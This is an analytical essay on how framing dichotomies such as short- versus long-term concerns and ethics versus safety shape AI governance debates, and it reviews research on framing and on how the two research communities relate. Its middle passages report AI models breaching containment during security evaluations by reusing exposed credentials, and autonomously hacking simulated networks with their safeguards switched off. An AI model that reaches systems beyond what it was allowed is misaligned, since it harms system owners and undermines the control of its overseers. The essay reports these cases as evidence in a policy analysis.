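# How framing dichotomies such as short- versus long-term concerns shape debates on AI governance

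## What a framing dichotomy is and how it could affect governance

AI governance is the rules and institutions through which people steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. It includes laws such as the European Union's AI Act, technical standards, public institutes that test AI models, AI companies' internal rules, and international bodies such as the United Nations. People who disagree about what these institutions should do often use a framing dichotomy, which presents an issue as a choice between two opposed options. Three such dichotomies recur in debates on AI.

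The most familiar framing dichotomy sets short-term concerns (harms from AI systems in use now or soon) against long-term concerns (risks tied to much more capable AI, or to effects far in the future). In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, an essay from before September 2024, the foreign policy specialist Ashby described a debate over whether governments should direct limited resources to "the macro existential or the more tangible near-term risks posed by AI". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Ashby placed Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, among the leading voices on existential risk, and noted that Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, had urged other countries to focus on near-term risks. Ashby thought governments should address both.

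Global and local governance differ in the territory that a rule covers, which may be a city, a state or province, a country, a region or the world. Ashby took the global side, calling for "a global governance approach to AI risks" with the United Nations as a main venue, because earlier international meetings had mostly involved countries with the means to develop AI. People on the local side want national, state or city governments to write the rules for the places where the systems operate.

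Governance is top-down when a central authority or group of experts makes decisions and applies them to others, and bottom-up when decisions come from affected people, communities, firms or practitioners. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-style texts that illustrate the contrast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction from AI, wants a coordinated international response to halt or strictly regulate AI development. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants marginalised communities to help decide which technologies to build and which to refuse. The investor Marc Andreessen also wants decisions to come from below, but from markets, which he calls "a discovery machine", so "bottom-up" can refer to two programmes that have very little in common.

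Two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, appear throughout these debates. AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability and harms from deployed systems, such as a facial recognition tool that leads police to the wrong person. Ashby names Joy Buolamwini, Kate Crawford and Safiya Noble among the experts who focus on these risks. AI safety centres on robustness (reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions), alignment (getting systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and severe risks from capable systems. This community includes MIRI and many researchers who study less dramatic failures.

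### What a frame is

The communication scholar Entman (1993), in *Framing*, offered a definition suited to studying texts: to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, or more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. This selection promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment, a remedy, or some combination of these. In Entman's example, journalists using the cold war frame in American foreign news treated certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and commended US support for the other side.

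MIRI's text, as Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it, contains all four elements. The problem is a superintelligent system that disempowers or kills humanity, part of the cause is a research community that does not take the danger seriously, the value at stake is survival, and the remedy is international control. In DAIR's text, the problem is present injustice, part of the cause is market-driven values, and the remedies include refusing to build harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. A reader could accept every factual statement in both texts and still get a different idea from each of what a regulator is for.

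Policy scholars often start from Martin Rein and Donald Schön, who located frames in the beliefs beneath a text. They defined frames as "structures of belief, perception, and appreciation which underlie policy positions" (quoted in Dodge and Metze, 2024, *Approaches to policy framing*). Their earlier definition, reproduced in *Between representation and narration*, describes a frame as a perspective from which people can make sense of an ill-defined situation and act on it. Rein and Schön used frames to explain why some controversies never end. Frames shape which facts seem relevant, so people with different frames cannot settle their dispute by gathering more facts. In the dispute over fracking for gas, for example, supporters counted economic benefits as the relevant facts and opponents counted environmental damage.

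The two definitions fit together well enough for the study of AI governance. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who is responsible and which remedies seem appropriate. Entman also warns that salience depends on the reader as well as the text, so finding a frame in a document does not by itself show that it influenced anyone.

### Equivalence and emphasis

Psychologists first demonstrated framing effects by changing the wording of a choice without changing the facts. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent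 chose the sure option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, only 22 percent chose the sure option.

The two pairs of programmes are identical. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same as losing 400, and the gamble also has an expected toll of 400 deaths (⅔ × 600). Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by how people value changes from a reference point. Each additional life saved adds a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 for certain is worth more than a third of the value of saving 600. Each additional death likewise adds a little less to the sense of loss, so a certain loss of 400 lives feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, and the gamble becomes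 attractive.

The finding has held up in replications, though with a smaller effect. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, describes a replication by 36 teams that found a combined effect 53 to 67 percent as large as the original. Gaines also gave 1,000 Americans a COVID policy choice in 2020 and found a gap of only about five percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications during the pandemic did find the effect.

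Disputes about AI rarely take this form. Someone who talks about biased facial recognition and someone who talks about AI-assisted bioweapons are stressing different facts, which is emphasis framing. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of a politician discussing poverty, who can stress that homelessness strips children of a right to secure housing or that it raises the cost of emergency shelters. In an example from Druckman (2001), opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally depend on whether people hear it described as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Entman cites surveys on AIDS in which a majority supported the rights of patients when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A review that Brugman co-wrote found that about nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments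 are emphasis frames.

A student who switches programmes in the disease problem is inconsistent, because only the wording has changed, but a voter who becomes more worried about AI after reading about bioweapons may have learned something. Some researchers would therefore drop emphasis frames from framing studies, as their effects are hard to separate from those of new information or of attention to the topic. Others reply that politicians and journalists mostly argue by emphasis, and that even equivalent wordings can carry information, for instance about what the speaker favours. The second group has the better case for AI governance, provided that nobody treats a shift in opinion as proof of manipulation.

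*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small in the more realistic studies that exposed people to competing frames, as public arguments about AI usually do.

### When a dichotomy is false

A dichotomy is genuine if its options are exclusive, so that choosing one rules out the other, and exhaustive, so that no further option exists, and if the line between them follows a real break rather than cutting a continuous scale at an arbitrary point. "Odd or even" meets all three conditions for whole numbers. "Tall or short" becomes exclusive and exhaustive once someone picks a cut-off height, but two people a centimetre either side of it hardly differ.

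The contrast between short- and long-term concerns does badly on all three counts. A government can fund work on hiring discrimination and on bioweapons in the same budget. Mike Kubzansky, chief executive of the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, points to a further camp, the effective accelerationists, who expect AI to bring abundance and prioritise neither kind of risk. How soon a harm might arrive is a matter of degree, and the labels "short-term" and "long-term" mix timing with several other dimensions. Levels of governance can also be combined, since a treaty, a national law and a city ordinance can all apply to the same system. A legislature can impose a duty from above and leave firms or affected communities to work out how to meet it.

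A false dichotomy can still contain decisions where choosing one option rules out the other. A national law either overrides a state law on a given point or leaves it standing, and no government can carry out both the halt MIRI wants and the acceleration Andreessen wants.

Compatible aims can still compete for resources. Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten hearing days for AI and divides them between present harms and existential risk. It can cover both, but once all ten days are filled, an extra day for one topic means one less for the other. Ashby's case for addressing both risks shows that the aims are compatible, but doesn't settle whether they compete for time. The committee could reduce the competition by finding more days or by holding hearings that serve both topics, as a session on independent testing of AI models might. Kubzansky argues that society cannot guard against longer-term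 risks without confronting AI in the present, which would make present work a condition of progress on longer-term risks. Determining which of these relationships holds in a given case requires evidence about budgets, staff and calendars.

### Four routes from frame to institution

Shifts in opinion do not directly produce laws or agencies. A framing dichotomy could influence them by changing which issues get attention, how the problem is defined, which options officials consider, or which coalitions form. Each of these effects would leave different evidence.

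The simplest effect is on attention. Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues gain policymakers' attention and others do not, and researchers study it largely by counting. Dodge and Metze describe work that measures how often a set of arguments appears in the media, how many arguments cluster together and how long the cluster lasts. If talk of existential risk displaced talk of present harms, the number of articles, hearings or bills on present harms should fall below its earlier trend as the number on existential risk rises. Growth in both would count against displacement, though one topic might have grown faster without the other.

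British alcohol policy shows how the definition of a problem can affect the response to it. In a study by Benjamin Hawkins and Chris Holden that Dodge and Metze discuss, officials who see heavy drinking as a public order issue turn to different agencies, interventions and measures of success from officials who see it as a public health issue. Campaigners tried to move the debate towards drinking across the whole population, and the alcohol industry responded by framing the problem as one of irresponsible individuals. In AI governance, evidence of a similar effect would appear in legal definitions of harm, the choice of lead agency and the tests an institute runs. Renaming an institute is weak evidence of such an effect if its staff, budget and tests stay the same.

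Entman's account of the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War comes closest to describing a framing dichotomy. The news offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably later, and political leaders tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Views outside that pair were not newsworthy by the usual standards of journalism. They won few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to consider them.

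This kind of narrowing is hard to document because the evidence for it is mainly what officials did not consider. A researcher has to find options that people proposed, in consultation responses or rejected amendments, and show that officials passed over them without weighing their merits. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that stories about AI narrow governance in this way, with one camp pressing for central control, another rejecting regulation and some critics seeing reform as futile. They base this on the content of three texts, which makes the claim plausible but does not show what any government failed to consider.

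Frames can also affect who works with whom. Kubzansky observes that people focused on existential risk and people focused on immediate harms both want guardrails, though for different reasons, and that their infighting hinders that goal. Such a split would be visible in joint letters, witness lists, shared funding and co-sponsored bills. The strongest evidence would be a group refusing to work with another that has overlapping demands, and giving the other group's camp as the reason. Separate campaigns alone could just reflect different expertise.

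The direction of causation is uncertain on all four routes. Dodge and Metze reviewed 68 articles on policy framing and found a basic disagreement over whether frames influence policies or policies are themselves expressions of framing. If a statute defines AI risk as catastrophic risk, the frame is already part of the statute, so calling it the cause explains little. Entman describes the frame in a news text as "the imprint of power", a record of which interests prevailed in the contest over it. A government that already wants to attract AI companies may likewise adopt whichever frame suits that aim. Process tracing, which means following a decision step by step through documents and interviews, can help to separate these possibilities. Researchers have to show that the frame was in use before the decision, that identifiable people brought it into the deliberations, and that lobbying, a scandal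 or a change of government explains the outcome less well. They can randomly assign individuals to different frames in experiments, but not whole governments, so claims about institutions depend on this slower and less certain kind of evidence.

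## What short-term and long-term mean

Disagreement over whether to worry about present or future AI sharpened in the mid-2010s. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, had begun to produce useful systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides of the resulting dispute presentists and futurists. Presentists want attention to go to existing and imminent AI, while futurists want it to go to AI that could radically transform the world. Baum based this description on reading and contact with both groups, not on a survey, and noted that some experts accept both claims.

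Futurism is the older position. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems built for one kind of task, and some avoided the topic of human-level machines for fear of losing respectability. Nanotechnology researchers later split in much the same way.

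Baum found several motives behind these positions. Some futurists simply want to build a general intelligence. Others argue on ethical grounds that if every life counts equally, and far more people will live in the future than live now, effects on the distant future outweigh almost everything else. Many presentists are engineers who prefer systems they can build and test, but others point to people whom AI already harms. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 about racial bias in software that assessed criminals in the United States, and called worry about superintelligence a distraction. Baum observes that both sides can appeal to equality. Opponents of racial bias insist that everyone alive counts the same, and futurists extend the principle to people not yet born, which can lead them to treat the biased software as minor.

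Baum hoped the factions would regroup around a shared concern for AI's effects on society. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that each side also had practical reasons to read the other's work. Policies and collaborations set up now to address privacy or algorithmic bias could affect how society handles much more capable systems. Researchers working on present issues could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who study the long term. Both papers assume that there are two kinds of issue and discuss how to connect them.

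### Four dimensions behind two labels

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that writers were using one pair of labels for four different contrasts. These contrasts, all matters of degree, are capabilities (whether an issue arises from today's AI systems or from much more advanced ones), impacts (whether the effects on society are immediate or much further in the future), certainty (how well anyone understands the issue), and extremity (how large the effects could be).

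Miles Brundage, in a 2017 guide to working in AI policy, defined short-term issues as those that society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced. The first definition depends on when an issue arises, and the second on what the technology can do. Some issues therefore fit neither definition, such as a harm from a present system that appears only in thirty years. Others fit both, such as online fraud, which society faces today and which better AI could make much worse.

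Other writers switched dimensions in different ways. Edward Parson and colleagues defined the short-term pole by existing or imminent applications and the long-term pole by "the existential risks of extreme AI advances", so their definition moves from timing to severity. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh described immediate challenges as having fairly clear players and parameters, and longer-term concerns as less certain. Baum was consistent, since both factions' claims are about capabilities. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote only five works, which is enough to show that writers switch dimensions but not how often.

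They treat capabilities and impacts as two meanings of "term", and certainty and extremity as motives for choosing what to work on. The funder Open Philanthropy, for example, said it preferred to work on developments that would affect more people, and more deeply. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, by contrast, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. These motives conflict because the most extreme outcomes tend to be the ones people understand least.

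### The Etzioni and Bostrom exchange

Prunkl and Whittlestone's main example of the confusion is a 2016 dispute. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had the professional association AAAI ask 193 of its fellows when we would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

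The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. The survey had not asked about danger, but Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about it, and more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or catastrophic for humanity on balance. Etzioni's figures also imply that three-quarters of his respondents expected superintelligence at some point.

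A distant danger can require work now if preparation takes a long time. Two advocates of research on AI risk had made this argument in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected smarter-than-human AI later than most AI scientists did, but thought that making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination. If superintelligence is 40 years away and preparation takes 30, work can wait ten years. If it is 25 years away, work should have started five years ago, although by Etzioni's standard the danger would only just count as foreseeable.

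Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and tractable the work was, and that the picture of two opposed camps encourages people to misjudge what the other side believes. That is plausible, but the exchange does not prove that the labels were to blame. Dafoe and Russell blamed a badly designed survey, and Etzioni was also reacting to press coverage. In a published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but did not address the argument about preparation.

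### The neglected middle

Prunkl and Whittlestone worried in 2020 that researchers sorting issues into two groups would overlook whatever fell between them. One neglected area was medium-term AI, meaning systems more advanced than those of the day but well short of superintelligence, and the changes AI might bring to different sectors within five to ten years (2025 to 2030).

The other neglected area was the lasting effects of present systems. Unfair decisions by today's algorithms could entrench inequality for generations, and applications that need large amounts of data could permanently change what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone drew a chart with capabilities on one axis and impacts on the other. They placed the AI Now Institute, where Crawford worked, in the corner for present systems and immediate effects. They put most of their own work in the area for present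 or slightly better systems with effects over decades, because few others were working there.

Four familiar issues show how much the labels "short-term" and "long-term" leave out. The scores are judgements as of December 2026, and the row on job loss is the most open to dispute.

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased risk scores in policing | Present, often simple | Immediate, possibly lasting for decades | High that bias occurs, low on its long-run effects | Severe for individuals, limited for society as a whole |
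| Job loss | Present to more advanced | Years to decades | Moderate that work will change, low on the number of jobs lost | Potentially very large, not existential by itself |
| AI-run cyberattacks | Present | Immediate and growing | High on what models can do in tests, lower on eventual damage | From one company to a country's infrastructure |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | Mostly more advanced | Unknown date, possibly permanent | Low | Up to human extinction |

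A risk score that leads to a longer prison sentence can affect a person's earnings and family long after a police force has replaced the software, even though risk scores seem to be the clearest example of a short-term issue. Job loss doesn't fit neatly under either label, because it involves both systems already on sale and systems that nobody has built, and its effects could unfold over a generation.

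Loss of control comes closest to being a purely long-term concern, but current systems already provide some evidence about it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world computer systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents show that containment can fail, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a more advanced system would resist its developers' attempts to shut it down.

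### Cyberattacks and the moving boundary

Cyberattacks would have scored differently a few years ago. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes an experiment on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier simulation, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

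The earlier simulation modelled a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, which the AI Security Institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AI-assisted hacking was never only a long-term concern, but an AI system that could break into a well-defended network by itself was clearly a long-term concern by Brundage's 2017 definition, because it required AI much more advanced than anything available then.

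The December test has limits. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the versions sold to the public might refuse the task. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, also found a large improvement, with GPT-5.6 Sol solving 17 percent of hard challenges and GPT-6 Astra solving 39 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, but none of these limits makes the capability a distant prospect again.

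Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used widely available hacking software with cheap models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The damage outside the laboratory so far therefore depends more on how cheaply people can run ordinary attacks than on what the best model can do, which is a good reason to score capabilities and impacts separately.

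Definitions such as Brundage's compare future AI with AI "today", so the boundary between short-term and long-term moves as the technology advances. A government that promised to address long-term risks in 2017 may have had very different AI systems in mind from one that made the same promise in 2026. Anyone who counts how often policy documents mention "long-term" risk has to allow for this, because a concern once called long-term can later be called short-term even if nobody's view of it has changed.

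The boundary can also move faster than forecasters expect. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then outpaced that too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over the two years that a legislature might take to pass a law, task length would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

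Shorter timelines therefore remove much of the difference in when capabilities arrive, and for some issues nearly all of it. They change the other dimensions less. A worker who loses a career at 30 still lives with the consequences for decades, however soon the capability appears, and an early arrival date is not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Ng's comparison with Mars no longer applies to AI-run hacking, which researchers can now study directly. It still partly applies to loss of control, because the systems that cause most concern do not yet exist.

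### Present harms that add up to catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that the harms usually called ethical or social could lead to an existential catastrophe. Many writers assume instead that existential risk must come from future systems. On the conventional view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to absorb shocks until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

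The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. A local fault spreads through the connections between AI systems, markets and institutions, and feedback makes it worse. For example, a government might increase surveillance, meet resistance from citizens, and respond with more surveillance. Past some threshold, another small shock can abruptly change the whole system.

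Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario's date for the cyberattack already looks late, since the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), from November, warns in its headline that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

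Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic did show that a shock can spread quickly around the world, but most of the disrupted economies and supply chains then recovered, so the hypothesis still requires a reason why recovery would fail.

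Kasirzadeh argues that if accumulated harm makes society fragile, a modest shock should be enough to bring it down. But the trigger in the illustration, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better illustration would compare the effects of the same shock with and without the earlier damage. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations that could do this but has not yet run them. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the thresholds lie and how to calculate the probability of crossing them.

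Societies also repair themselves. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that AI is helping developers find and fix software flaws faster than ever, with more than a thousand patches to the Linux kernel in a single month. Researchers can measure whether repair keeps pace with damage by tracking how long societies take to recover from shocks of similar size. Recovery should take longer if resilience is declining, so steady or falling recovery times would count against the hypothesis.

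The accumulative hypothesis is coherent, but there is little direct evidence for it yet. It still matters to the contrast between short- and long-term concerns because it shows how present capabilities and extreme outcomes can belong to the same issue. Kasirzadeh accepts, however, that many social risks have no existential implications. Campaigners can object to biased risk scores because they keep people in prison for extra years, without appealing to existential risk.

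### What the contrast still captures

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone dropped the labels, including moral ones that no forecast of AI progress can settle. One is over discounting, or how much less a future harm should count than the same harm today. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,000 deaths a century from now count for about as much as 52 deaths today, while at a rate of zero they count in full. Baum's ethically motivated futurists use a rate close to zero. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention other moral views that favour present issues, such as a special duty to people now alive, or priority for the worst off.

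People also differ over how much evidence a risk needs before it deserves attention. Baum describes futurists who think any nonzero chance of an AI takeover is enough. For example, a 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. A presentist can answer that nobody knows whether the chance is 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent, which would reduce the expected deaths to 80,000, and that problems with known victims should come first. Dafoe and Russell reply that confident dismissals have a poor record. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is possible, but it does not help anyone choose between 0.1 percent and 0.001 percent.

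Prunkl and Whittlestone read the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom as centrally about tractability, or how much difference work can make. Disagreement about tractability is also the most likely of these disagreements to change. In 2016 a sceptic could reasonably say there was nothing to test. Researchers can now run experiments on models that break into computer networks, though they still have to argue about how far the results apply to more advanced systems.

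People's answers to these questions need not match the two camps. Someone who cares only about people alive today may rank loss of control above every other AI risk if they expect systems that could cause it within ten years. Someone who gives full weight to future generations may work on police risk scores because they think the rules governments write for simple systems now will shape the later rules for powerful ones.

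## How far the time contrast divides researchers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the sharpest criticism came from other researchers who also wanted to protect society from AI. They objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. Press coverage and social media posts helped turn the exchange into a story about two camps, with AI ethics focused on short-term concerns and AI safety on long-term ones.

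Calling a group of researchers a "camp" can mean that they share beliefs, write papers together, study the same problems or attack their opponents. A group can do any one of these without the others.

### The "false binary"

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024, first released in December 2023), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call the story of two camps a "false binary". In the stereotype they describe, ethics researchers care about bias, inequality and mistreated workers, trace these harms to society, and dismiss recent excitement about AI as hype. The stereotypical safety researcher cares mainly about human extinction, treats it as a technical problem, and draws on the philosophy of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources.

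The stereotypes fail partly because opinions on AI don't divide neatly into two sets. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies profit from talk of extinction, and whether it is dangerous to let anyone download a powerful model. Their answers may correlate with the divide between ethics and safety, but many people combine them in ways that neither stereotype describes. Many participants belong to neither camp, including security professionals, open-source developers and accelerationists. Both the political left and right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it. The two research communities also blame some of the same causes, such as competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies.

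Bristow and colleagues find that safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. They also find that safety research tends to reflect utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations. Ethics research tends to give priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens.

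The paper relies heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts, and withholds some references to protect individuals. It shows that many people don't fit the stereotypes, but it doesn't show what proportion of researchers they make up.

### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for the two camps in co-authorship records. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "predictive policing". A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

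Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety (2,874 papers), those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics (2,959), and those that matched both as mixed (609). Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers together.

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same field. The share was 83.1 percent among authors with at least two papers. Random pairing across two groups of roughly equal size would give about 50 percent.

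They tested this figure against two null models, which are randomized versions of the network. In the first, they kept every link but shuffled the labels among the authors. In the second, they kept each author's number of links but changed which authors were linked. After 1,000 runs of each, they concluded that chance was very unlikely to produce so much homophily.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. The best-connected 5 percent of authors carried 88.1 percent of these chains. (The abstract attributes the figure to 5 percent of papers, but the table ranks authors.) In the null models, the top 5 percent still carried 86.4 percent with shuffled labels and 77.0 percent with rewired links, so most of the concentration comes from the way a few prolific authors connect any research network. Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between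 the fields unusually fragile, but when they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share carried by the top 5 percent fell by more in both null models than in the real network.

A bigger difficulty is that the homophily calculation must have left out mixed authors or moved them into one of the two groups. The table of author labels lists 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, or 51 percent, as mixed. According to the homophily figures, 73.5 percent of safety authors' links and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links stay within their own field. For every 100 links between the fields, those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 links within a field, which matches the reported overall figure of 83.1 percent and leaves no links for a separate mixed group.

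Leaving out mixed authors would make homophily 100 percent automatically. A paper's keywords count towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written any of these papers together. Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned mixed authors to the field they leaned towards. If so, the 83.1 percent figure is probably too high as a measure of preference, because writing a paper together pulls both authors towards the same label. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, since it also breaks the connection between authors' labels and their papers.

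A second network in the study avoids the problem by linking papers that share an author and labeling each paper from its own text. Homophily was 71.2 percent overall but only 46.5 percent for safety papers, so more than half of their links crossed the divide. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics author pairs, fewer than the 21.5 percent expected with shuffled labels. But they connected only 15.0 percent of author pairs within ethics, so ethics authors could reach a slightly larger share of safety authors than of other ethics authors.

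The 51 percent figure should also be read with caution. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so an author could be counted as mixed because of one technical paper on AI transparency. Researchers seem to cluster by field, but a large share of those who publish repeatedly have at least some work in both.

### Silence and open quarrel

Researchers can know people in another field and still ignore its arguments, or respond to its arguments without knowing anyone who holds them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, first released in March and revised in the autumn, examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat each other's arguments. They gathered 3,555 papers: 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.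 OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it addresses the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it combines the two fields' ideas). Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low on the two scales give four modes of engagement.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
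|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |

A confrontational paper tries to discredit the other field. A coexisting paper places the other field's topics beside its own without discussing that field's arguments, while a bridging paper takes up those arguments and looks for problems to work on jointly. The model could not score 19 papers because their full text was unavailable. It scored 95.4 percent of the rest as disengaged.

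Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring can't detect a refusal. A paper that improves a fairness metric and never mentions AI safety counts as disengaged, although its author may have had no reason to mention it. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. The 95.4 percent therefore measures silence about the other field, which could come from hostility, ignorance or ordinary specialisation.

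Open confrontation is rare and comes mostly from ethics, which produced 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, while safety produced six. Some of the ethics papers argue that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Others argue that attention to future threats hides present harms. Safety papers were more likely to use coexistence or bridging. The imbalance may reflect a grievance among ethics researchers, who, according to Bristow and colleagues, feel that safety attracts more money and political access. Genre may also contribute, since ethics conferences publish critical essays and much of the safety collection is technical. Even in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, authors seldom rejected a risk or a remedy. A second model recorded 1,254 positions in these papers, of which 71 percent endorsed the risk or remedy under discussion and 1.4 percent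 contested it.

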